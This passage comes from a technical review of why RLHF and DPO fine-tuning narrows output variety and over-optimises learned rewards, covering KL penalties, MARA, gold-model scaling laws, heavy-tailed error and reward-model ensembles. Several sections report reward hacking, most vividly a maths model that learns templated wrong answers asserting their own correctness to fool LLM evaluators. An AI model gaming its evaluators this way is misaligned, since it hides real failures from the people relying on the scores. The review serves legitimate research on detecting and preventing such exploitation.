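*Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) makes the same argument for image generators. If a single picture has the highest reward, its probability approaches 100% as β approaches zero. If several tie for the highest, they share the probability in proportion to their original probabilities.

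*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that was possible before training keeps a probability above zero. The proof is correct, but the guarantee is very weak, since it still allows an answer to become so rare that it comes up once in 22,000 attempts, and a user is unlikely to see it.

When two outputs have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1. If one was ten times as common as the other before training, it still is afterwards, whatever β is. Verifiable rewards typically give every correct answer 1 and every incorrect answer 0, so lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change how common one correct answer is relative to another.

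GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they call a solution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have high probability, but it isn't a loss of variety in the sense used here. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 10% of the time, by another 1% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Perfect training would bring the two methods to about 91% and 9%, making the rarer method nine times as common as before. The exact solution therefore preserves the reference model's imbalance between outputs with equal rewards, and any further narrowing must have another cause.

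If both the rewards and the starting probabilities differ, β determines which output ends up more likely. In a simulation with 100 possible outputs, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the more common of two good outputs a reward of 0.75 and the rarer one a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the two become equally likely at β = 0.132, and in the simulation the more likely output changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10. With three or more good outputs, usually no value of β makes them all equally likely.

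### When people disagree

An accurate reward can also suppress minority preferences. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. A reward model that fits these choices exactly scores A 1.39 higher than B, which is the natural logarithm of the 4-to-1 odds. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that training raises such odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, 4 to 1 becomes about a million to one, so a model that began by giving both answers equally often now gives A 99.9999% of the time. At the same β, a 55–45 split becomes 88–12. Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and smaller values make the effect stronger. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse.

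Siding with the majority is harmful if the 20% really do prefer B, but it removes noise if they made mistakes. Slocum and colleagues report that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one of their datasets, and that much of this disagreement may be noise.

They trace the problem to the KL penalty, which does two jobs at once. It rewards the model for spreading its probability widely (entropy), and it charges the model for outputs that are improbable under the reference model (cross-entropy). Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives entropy its own weight, written here as η:

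$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] + \eta\, H(\pi) - \beta\, H(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

H(π) is the entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy. When η equals β, this is the usual objective. Otherwise, the best solution takes the usual solution's probabilities, raises them to the power β/η and rescales them to sum to 1. If η is twice β, the power is one half, and odds of a million to one fall to a thousand to one. If η is 1 and the reference model favours neither answer, the model gives A exactly 80% of the time.

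Slocum and colleagues tested the method on 7-billion-parameter Mistral models. It increased variety with less damage to quality than the usual approach of raising the sampling temperature, which adds randomness at every word and soon produces gibberish. On the hardest problems in a set of grade-school maths questions, it beat standard DPO by 10% when each model had 128 attempts, but standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. Quality fell at high values of η, so in practice they recommend a setting well short of proportional representation.

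### Reversing the penalty

Another proposal is to change the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty, reverse KL, averages over the tuned model's outputs, while forward KL averages over the reference model's. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering". If we fit a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL stretches it over both.

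GX-Chen and colleagues point out that this contrast arises because a single bell curve cannot fit two peaks. A flexible network can, and it will match a two-peaked target under either divergence. What matters is whether the target has two peaks in the first place. With a forward-KL penalty, the best solution is

$$\pi(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - r(y)}$$

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Two outputs with equal rewards have the same denominator, so odds of 10 to 1 again stay at 10 to 1. When rewards differ, Λ approaches the highest reward as β shrinks, and the best output takes almost all the probability.

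Switching to forward KL weakens the collapse at a given β but does not prevent it. For two outputs that start out equally likely, a reward gap of 0.01 at β = 0.001 leads to odds of about 20 to 1 under forward KL, compared with 22,000 to 1 under the usual penalty. At β = 0.0001, the odds under forward KL reach about 200 to 1.

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of divergence affects variety. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) describes it as key to preserving variety but neglected, whereas *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that reverse KL, forward KL and a symmetric mixture of the two all fail to prevent collapse. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) attribute the loss of variety to the way training approaches its target, arguing that reverse KL makes a model concentrate on some high-probability regions of the target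 and neglect others. This is compatible with the analysis by GX-Chen and colleagues, since a model could fail to match its target even when that target is varied.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* also attributes the narrowing to reverse KL, and proposes training that approximates forward KL towards a target built from sampled outputs. This differs from adding a forward-KL penalty to the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the penalised objective does not, in general, minimise forward KL towards any fixed target, so the penalty's failure doesn't show that the proposed training would fail.

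### Adjusting the reward

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy is to change the target by adjusting the reward. Two outputs end up equally likely when r(y) + β log π_ref(y) is the same for both. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), makes this true for every output that scores above a chosen threshold. It picks the good output z with the highest reference probability as an anchor, and replaces the reward of each good output with

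$$\bar r(y) = r(z) + \beta\,\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]$$

Rewards below the threshold don't change. The rarer a good output was before training, the larger its bonus. The bonuses can be tiny. At β = 0.001, a bonus of only 0.0023 turns 10-to-1 odds into even odds.

In the first test, a small language model had to pick 1 or 2 at random, and any correctly formatted answer earned the same reward. With ordinary training, all but one run collapsed onto a single number. With MARA, many runs learned the format and still gave the two numbers almost equally often. The reward came from a simple check of the format, so reward-model bias did not cause the collapse under ordinary training.

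However, the exact solution doesn't fully explain the collapse. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the original model already favoured, but some settled on 2. With equal rewards, the exact solution would have kept the original model's odds. Something in the training process must have pushed these runs away from that solution.

A more realistic test used a chat model, Qwen3-1.7B, and a learned reward model from the Skywork series. A second reward model scored the quality of answers to new prompts. Variety in meaning is the average distance between answers in a neural network's representation of them, and the last column gives the number of clearly different answers out of ten.

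| Training | Quality | Variety in meaning | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO, a similar method | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| RLOO with MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| RLOO with MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA improved quality and increased the number of different answers, although the standard errors on that number are about 0.25. Under every method, outputs varied less in meaning than the untrained model's. One possible reason is that MARA equalises the probability of individual texts rather than kinds of text, so an idea that the model can express in many ways still gets a larger share of the probability.

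The results for drug design were similar. MARA helped a model find 4–12% more unique high-scoring molecules than the standard method, though most of these gains were no larger than the variation between runs. The molecules were about as structurally varied as before.

We can't use MARA to tell whether the objective or the reward model caused a collapse, even if it restores variety. MARA gives good outputs new rewards that ignore the differences between their original scores, so the new rewards leave out real differences in quality along with any bias among those outputs.

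### How ties break during training

Two theoretical accounts explain how training can upset a tie that the exact solution would preserve. One comes from Sinha, Elango and Liu, in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They study a very simple learner, which has one adjustable number for each possible output and follows the ordinary gradient of the average reward. In this case, the log-odds between outputs i and j change at the rate

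$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j$$

where p is an output's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. The probabilities appear because the model produces common outputs more often and so reinforces them more often. If two outputs are equally good and better than average, the more common one pulls ahead.

The model starts with a 10% chance of using one correct method and a 1% chance of using another, so the odds between them are 10 to 1. If all its wrong answers are treated as a single output with the remaining 89%, solving the equations shows that these odds grow to about 77 to 1 when accuracy reaches 90% and about 250 to 1 at 99%, even though the reward is perfect throughout.

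Sinha and colleagues conclude that maximising expected reward makes collapse inevitable, but their equation depends on the kind of update. Under the natural gradient, the idealisation used earlier for training without a penalty, the log-odds between two answers change at the rate r_i − r_j, whatever their current probabilities, so answers with equal rewards keep the same relative probabilities. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) states more precisely that when all correct answers earn the same reward, every way of dividing the probability among them is equally good by the objective, and the training dynamics determine which one the model reaches.

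A KL penalty also changes the outcome. Sinha and colleagues state that their equation holds regardless of KL regularisation, as long as the objective is still expected reward, but adding a penalty changes the objective. The penalty opposes any shift in the odds away from 10 to 1, and the best solution has odds of exactly 10 to 1. Sinha and colleagues accept that the penalty opposes the drift, and add that it needs careful tuning. Its effect is weak when β is small, so a run that stops early may end far from the best solution.

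Their remedy is to divide each reward by the output's current probability, which cancels the advantage that common outputs have. The model then settles on probabilities proportional to the rewards. They tested this on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid answers, with a validity check as the reward. GRPO's samples covered 16% of the valid answers on causal puzzles, 32% on three-dimensional reconstruction and 10% on logical expressions. With the correction, coverage rose to 44%, 90% and 61%. The comparison leaves out the untuned model, so it doesn't show how much GRPO had reduced variety.

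The remedy would be hard to use with a learned reward model. Only differences between Bradley-Terry scores are meaningful, and the scores can be negative, so "proportional to the reward" is not well defined. The method also estimates probabilities by counting repeated outcomes within a group, which is difficult when every essay or picture is different.

The other account concerns limited sampling. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove that common correct answers are more likely to gain probability because training is more likely to encounter them. A correct answer with probability π appears at least once in N samples with probability

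$$1 - (1 - \pi)^N$$

With 16 samples, a method the model uses 10% of the time has an 81% chance of appearing at least once, but one it uses 1% of the time has only a 15% chance. In one formal model, a correct answer that is never sampled gets no reward, just like a wrong one. The training signal therefore systematically favours common answers, even though the check for correctness is accurate. Real training draws new samples at every step, so a rare method has further chances, but it may become rarer in the meantime.

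Gai and colleagues call this selection bias. They also describe a reinforcement bias, in which rewarded answers gain probability in proportion to their original probability. In the earlier example, perfect training adds about 81 percentage points to the common method and 8 to the rare one. The odds between them stay at 10 to 1, as in the tie result. Reinforcement bias therefore doesn't reduce variety among correct answers, even by Gai and colleagues' own measure, which depends only on each answer's share of the correct total. Of the two biases, only selection bias can change the odds between equally rewarded answers.

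Their correction, differential smoothing, gives improbable answers a bonus if they are correct and a penalty if they are wrong. For correct answers with equal rewards, the bonus has the same form as MARA's. In one experiment, a model tuned with GRPO was 9.5 percentage points more likely than the untuned model to answer correctly in one attempt, but 3.8 points less likely to get at least one correct answer in 8,192 attempts, which suggests that it had lost some rare correct solutions. With differential smoothing, the tuned model was 12.7 points ahead with one attempt and still 1.6 points ahead with 8,192.

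### Bias as a tie-breaker

These results show that collapse doesn't require a biased reward, but bias can still cause it. A biased reward model can score one of two equally good outputs higher than the other, and training amplifies this gap like any other.

Bias can also change which output is more common. Suppose again that one of two equally good outputs is ten times as common as the other. With an unbiased reward, the exact solution never reverses that order. With a bias of 0.01 towards the rarer output and β = 0.001, that output becomes about 2,200 times as common as the other. So if a tuned model converges on something that its reference model rarely produced and that people don't think is better, an error in the reward is a likely explanation. The training process can occasionally have the same effect, as in the runs that settled on 2.

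Random error also breaks ties, but in a different direction for each prompt. Training might favour glossy pictures for one portrait prompt and matt ones for another, so pictures for the same prompt would become alike while the whole collection stayed varied. A bias towards gloss would favour glossy pictures for both prompts, making the collection less varied too.

How much a biased reward narrows the output depends on how the true differences in quality compare with β. Suppose that 31 jokes differ in true quality by at most 0.001 and that β is 0.01. An unbiased reward would change the odds between any two jokes by at most about 10%, so nearly all the variety would remain. If the reward model overrates one joke by 0.1, however, that joke will make up more than 99% of the output, and the bias will be the whole cause of the collapse. But if one joke really is better than the rest by 0.1, the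 model will converge on it without any bias. A bias of 0.1 towards a different joke would then split the output between the two, and a larger bias would make the worse joke dominate. Correcting the reward in that last case would produce a better joke but no more variety.

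## Experiments with a known true reward: systematic bias or random error?

A model can lose its variety even under a perfect reward, but over-optimisation requires a reward model that makes mistakes. To find out whether those mistakes are mostly bias or mostly random error, researchers need the true reward of far more outputs than people could judge. They have therefore built experiments in which an automated substitute for human judgement defines the true reward. These experiments measure quality but not variety, so they test whether optimisation exploits bias but not whether this leads to mode collapse.

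### A large model in place of the human judge

In 2022, Gao and colleagues set the pattern for these experiments by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against one proxy at a time and scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

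The gold score rose, peaked and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, two formulas describe the gain in gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The coefficient a mainly sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how strongly the gains erode. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

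Larger proxies were less prone to over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, the coefficient *a* was about the same for every proxy size, while *b* shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times brought no improvement, but using four times as many different comparisons did.

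A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly identical, so the larger model was no better at exploiting the proxy's mistakes.

A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Its effect was much like ending the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A penalty can still affect variety, as it did in Liu and colleagues' PickScore runs.

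Gao and colleagues suggest that random error accounts for the gold score's slower initial rise, and that b mostly reflects the proxy's failures on unfamiliar outputs. If so, retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons during optimisation should reduce those failures but not the random error. They calculate, without having run the experiment, that splitting the same total distance into k rounds would add b·d·log k to the final gold score if a and b stay the same in every round.

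### How much preference data optimisation needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one and test it. They treat the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If the developer has M comparisons and lets the model move by a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain in true reward obeys

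$$\text{gain} \le \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The formula combines two limits. First, a model that moves by K can gain at most σ√(2K), however good its information. The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and the data contain no information about the rest. The best of N draws from a normal distribution lies at most about σ√(2 log N) above the mean, so the gain is at most about σ√(2 log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues also prove that some choice of comparisons and proxy achieves a gain within a constant factor of the bound.

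For example, with 100,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the bound stops rising at a distance of K = 7.6, where it is 3.9σ. A million comparisons would raise it to only 4.5σ. The allowed distance should therefore grow with the logarithm of the amount of data.

Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model built on Llama and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters built on Qwen3. The gold model compared 300 pairs of answers for each of up to 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site. The researchers trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then applied best-of-n sampling to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score reached for any n.

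For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for one in M. Replacing best-of-n sampling with an approximation of the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective gave similar results. Replacing the gold model's deterministic labels with random ones drawn using the Bradley-Terry formula changed 33.6% of the labels, but the √log M law still explained about 95% or more of the variation for the two smaller proxies.

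For the smallest proxy, though, √log M and log M fit the data too similarly to tell apart, with log M explaining 99.0%. The experiment also added data by increasing the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the law may describe the benefit of covering more topics as well as that of having more comparisons. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual language-model training to future work.

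The law limits how far the true reward can rise, but it doesn't explain why the true reward falls. In the proof, the proxy gives each answer its expected true reward given the comparisons. On average, the true reward rises as much as such a proxy does, so harder optimisation never does harm. A shortage of data therefore makes the true reward fall only if the reward model also extrapolates wrongly from the data it has.

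### The case against random error

Independent, normally distributed error slows progress without reversing it, as the formula from Gao and colleagues showed. The same holds if the error depends on the true reward, as long as the proxy and the true reward are jointly normal and positively correlated. Let their correlation among the reference model's outputs be ρ, and let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward. In the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, the true reward then rises by

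$$\sqrt{2}\,\rho\,\sigma\,d$$

where d is again the square root of the KL divergence. Suppose that the error is independent of the true reward and has nine times its variance. Then ρ is 0.32, and the model gains about a third as much at each distance as it would from a perfect reward, but the gain never shrinks. The formula has a counterpart to a in the fitted curves and none to b.

Bias doesn't make the true reward fall in this setting either. If a reward model gives a bonus for every extra word, and length makes no difference to readers, some of the optimisation goes into adding words, so quality still rises, but more slowly. The true reward falls only if its relation to the proxy changes as optimisation proceeds.

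A simple model of length shows how that can happen. Let s be an answer's length, measured in standard deviations from the average and normally distributed. Suppose that the proxy is just s but that the true reward is s − s²/8, because readers like longer answers only up to a point. Among the reference model's answers, the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of 0.98, so the proxy looks excellent. In the exact solution, training with a penalty of strength β raises the average length by 1/β, and the true reward changes by

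$$\frac{1}{\beta} - \frac{1}{8\beta^2} = \sqrt{2}\,d - \frac{d^2}{4}$$

The true reward peaks at β = 0.25 and returns to its starting level at β = 0.125. The curve has the form d(a − b·d), which also fitted best-of-n sampling. Adding independent normal noise to the proxy would stretch the curve over a longer distance without changing its peak height. A single bias is therefore enough to produce over-optimisation of this shape, though other mistakes could produce a similar curve.

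Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming normal distributions. They prove a covariance formula of the same form as the one Shapira and colleagues derived for sycophancy, with the true reward in place of the trait. When β is small, the result depends on the outputs with the highest proxy scores. If those outputs are poor, the true reward falls, even if the proxy is accurate for all other outputs.

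### When the highest scores are mostly error

Random error can also make the highest-scoring outputs poor if it is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors become rarer more slowly than exponentially. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, with such error, a model can reach any average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference model.

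It does this by slightly raising the probability of outputs with huge errors. Suppose one output in a billion has an error of 1,000. A model that produces such outputs 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy reward by about 10 at a KL divergence of 0.15. If the error were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising its average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50. With heavy tails, even larger and rarer errors can produce the same gain at a smaller divergence.

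A strict KL penalty therefore can't guarantee that a high proxy reward reflects any improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target. They also consider keeping only outputs whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail than the true reward, raising the threshold far enough brings the average true reward back to that of the reference model. The average can't fall below that level, because a better output is always more likely to pass. If stricter selection made outputs worse than the reference model's, the error would have to depend on quality.

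Error without heavy tails can also make the true reward fall. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the true reward has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For mediocre outputs, those with a true reward between −1 and 1, the proxy adds normal error with a standard deviation of 2. For all others it is exact. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the proxy isn't biased for or against mediocre outputs. Keeping only outputs with a proxy score above 1 gives an average true reward of about 0.7. Raising the threshold to 4 lowers the average to about 0.3, because nearly all the outputs that pass are mediocre ones with large positive errors.

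Random error can thus produce over-optimisation, but only if it has heavy tails or is larger for worse outputs. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chat model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for strings of text with extreme scores. Producing the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

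Scores without heavy tails suggest, but don't prove, that the errors also lack them. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the falls in true reward seen by Gao and colleagues probably came from errors that depended on quality. They acknowledge that a more thorough search might find heavier tails, and that OpenAI's reward models might have had them.

### Averaging several reward models

Ensembles allow a more direct test. An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and combines the results. Averaging removes errors that differ between the members but not errors that they share. If J reward models have errors of equal variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

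$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

as Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out. Five reward models with uncorrelated errors cut the variance to a fifth. With a correlation of 0.5, they cut it only to 0.6 of its original value, and no number of additional models could bring it below 0.5.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove the matching result for training. Suppose a model is tuned on the average reward from an ensemble of reward models. As the ensemble grows, the tuned model's true reward approaches that of a model tuned on the members' shared expected reward, including any bias in that expected reward. Over-optimisation that persists with a large ensemble must therefore come from errors the members share.

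However, errors shared by ensemble members are not always biases. Members trained on the same comparisons may all learn the same labelling mistakes. Averaging reduces random error, but it also dilutes a bias found in only one member.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used the gold-model design in an early test, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on human preference data. They trained five small proxies on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and combined the scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the proxies. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators.

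With clean labels, best-of-n sampling against any of the three ensemble scores showed no over-optimisation, even with 12,500 answers to choose from. With flipped labels, sampling against the plain average led to over-optimisation, but sampling against the two cautious scores did not. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious scores reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (β = 0.01) prevented it. Preventing it with a single reward model required a penalty 20 times as large, which substantially reduced the final gold score.

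Much of the error in these small proxies was therefore specific to each proxy's random seed. The plain average failed with flipped labels, perhaps because all five proxies learned from the same labels and shared some of the resulting errors, or perhaps because five proxies were too few to average out the extra noise.

The result for human preferences was less favourable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) examined how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time, on both summarisation and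 dialogue.

Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single reward models. So part of the error came from the pretrained network, and an ensemble built on only one pretrained network could not reveal it. Some reward hacking remained even after averaging over the more diverse ensembles. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual accuracy and too long when it measured overall quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. These errors have a clear direction, so they are biases in the sense used here.

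In a more recent test, reported in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters on grade-school maths problems. The true reward was the accuracy of its answers, which is a matter of fact and doesn't depend on a gold model. The proxy reward came from a language model that read each solution and was asked "Is the answer correct?" The higher the probability it gave to "Yes", the higher the reward.

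Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the correct answers. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions became formulaic, repeated the final answer many times, and included phrases asserting that the answer was the only logical conclusion. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the evaluator's output tends to agree with any claim a text contains.

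They then averaged the scores of four evaluators from different developers: the Qwen model they were training, plus fixed Llama, SmolLM3 and Mistral models. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training. The language model had learned to produce templated wrong solutions that most of the evaluators accepted. When they instead used the single evaluator and gave it the correct answer for 1% of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly.

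This is the clearest evidence that shared bias can cause over-optimisation, since four separately developed models are unlikely to have the same random errors. The study reports that most evaluators agreed, so a large rise in one evaluator's score is unlikely to explain the rise in the average. However, the evaluators were general language models answering a question, with no training on preferences, and the study did not try the cautious scores that had worked for Coste and colleagues.

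Two audits by Afrin and Shihab help show how much averaging reward models can achieve. In one, averaging four reward models helped only as much as averaging about 1.5 models with independent errors. That figure may be too low, because the audit measured errors against another learned model. Afrin and Shihab prove that random error in such a model looks exactly like an error shared by all the models being averaged.

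The other audit avoided this problem by using maths problems with known answers. A small language model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the reward models picked the one they scored highest. Averaging five reward models instead of using one clearly reduced how much the chosen solution's score overstated its quality. But it raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points, to 10%, although 37% of the problems had at least one correct solution among the 32. The language model rarely solved these problems, so the numbers may differ for stronger models.

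Afrin and Shihab also prove that a shared error can't be detected from the scores alone. If every member of an ensemble overrates glossy pictures by the same amount, the scores look exactly as they would if glossy pictures really were better. Low disagreement within an ensemble is therefore no evidence that its average is unbiased.

### Over-optimisation with no separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit. Yet Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall in DPO and in two related methods, IPO and SLiC. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using seven values of β. In place of a true reward, they used how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human-written one.

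For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the models moved further from the reference model. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimised almost immediately, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did so. With small values of β, models often performed best after a quarter of a pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these win rates well, although a quadratic in d fitted them about equally well.

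Length seemed the obvious cause of the fall in win rate, because DPO amplifies the preference for long answers in its training data. Rafailov and colleagues therefore added a length correction to the objective. This changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model, but the win rate still rose and then fell, and the correction may even have made the fall worse.

Their explanation is that the comparisons leave the model's behaviour largely undetermined. Suppose the data contain only two comparisons between answers A and B, and each answer wins once. The DPO loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. If the two started out equal, a model that gives each a 50% chance reaches this minimum, but so does one that gives each the same tiny chance and nearly always produces answer C, which was never in a comparison. In a small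 artificial task with a single comparison, all three methods shifted probability to sequences that were absent from the data.

This failure can occur even if the comparisons are unbiased. The reward model's scores for answers outside the data depend on how the network generalises, which may be systematic without reflecting annotators' preferences.

The result weakens any claim that a single bias explains over-optimisation. Training can amplify a bias in the reward without that bias causing the fall in quality. Once training corrects for length, it can exploit some other error. Correcting HPS-v2.1's bias towards glossy images might have the same limited effect on image generators. But the experiment isn't decisive even for length, because the correction may have been incomplete and GPT-4 may have its own length bias.

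### What a gold model leaves out

Gold-model experiments probably understate the role of bias, because they treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition. If the gold model learned from its annotators to overrate confident answers, a proxy that copies this preference is not counted as wrong. Yet annotators' tastes are a likely source of the biases that audits have found, such as image reward models' preference for attractive faces.

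Gao and colleagues built the gold model and the proxies from the same family of language models, so they may share other biases, which the experiment can't detect because the gold model's scores are treated as the truth. Aouad and colleagues reduced this problem by using different model families, and Rentschler and Roberts avoided it by checking answers to maths problems. But such a check measures correctness rather than taste, so it can't show what happens when a reward model overrates polished writing or a familiar style.

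Researchers could measure the effect of bias by adding it to a gold model's labels. Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels at random. Researchers could train other proxies on the same comparisons, with the same number of labels flipped but always in favour of the longer answer. If the gold score fell earlier or further with these proxies, the difference would show how much more damage bias does than random error.

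## Other causes proposed and tested in image generators

The experiments with a known true reward did not measure variety, and nearly all of them used language models. Researchers who tune image generators have proposed other causes for the damage, and some also measured variety. Most tested their explanation by changing part of the training while keeping the same reward. If that change preserves the generator's variety, the reward's biases alone can't have been enough to destroy it.

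### Scores on unfamiliar pictures

He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, blame the scores given to pictures outside the range where the reward is reliable. Gao and colleagues gave much the same explanation for language models, but GARDO's also covers rule-based rewards, which check only certain attributes of a picture. The usual remedy, a KL penalty on every picture, also discourages the model from making pictures that deserve their high scores. GARDO therefore penalises only pictures with suspicious scores.

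To find these, it has two other reward models score the same batch: ImageReward and a predictor of aesthetic ratings. Training doesn't try to raise their scores. The measure of disagreement is

$$U(x) = w_{\text{proxy}}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big[w_1(x) + w_2(x)\big]$$

Each w is the share of the batch that a picture outscores on one model, either the proxy reward or one of the two others. If a picture outscores 95% of the batch on the proxy but only 30% and 20% on the others, U is 0.70. The KL penalty at first applies to the 10% of pictures with the highest U. That percentage then grows or shrinks slightly as the average disagreement reaches new highs or lows.

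A high U doesn't show why the proxy disagrees with the other two models. The picture may be unlike the proxy's training data, or the proxy may have a bias that the others lack. The measure also misses shared biases. For example, HPS and ImageReward both rank pictures of White people highest, so ImageReward would be little help in detecting that bias in HPS.

GARDO also replaces its reference model with the current model whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after 100 updates at the latest. This lets training continue to improve the generator, but it also removes the limit on how far the generator can drift. If the penalty covered every picture and training reached the exact solution before each replacement, each round would multiply a picture's probability by e to the power r/β (before rescaling). Ten rounds at β = 0.1 would then have the same effect as one round at β = 0.01.

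GARDO uses a separate bonus to protect variety. DINOv3, an image-recognition network, turns each of the 24 pictures made for a prompt into an embedding, and GARDO measures each picture's distance from its nearest neighbour. It multiplies the picture's advantage by this distance only if the advantage is positive, so a bad picture isn't rewarded for being unusual. These distances are usually far below 1, so the formula, taken literally, shrinks positive advantages, especially those of near-duplicates.

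He and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two rule-based rewards. The text-legibility reward compares the words a text reader finds in the picture with the words the prompt asked for, and GenEval checks the objects in the picture. They measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of four pictures made from the same prompt, over 200 prompts. (The table multiplies this by 100.) This comparison is more direct than most of those in DivGenBench, which pools pictures from different prompts.

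| Method | Legibility | HPSv3 | Variety | GenEval | HPSv3 | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.84 | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.15 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.60 |
| The same, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
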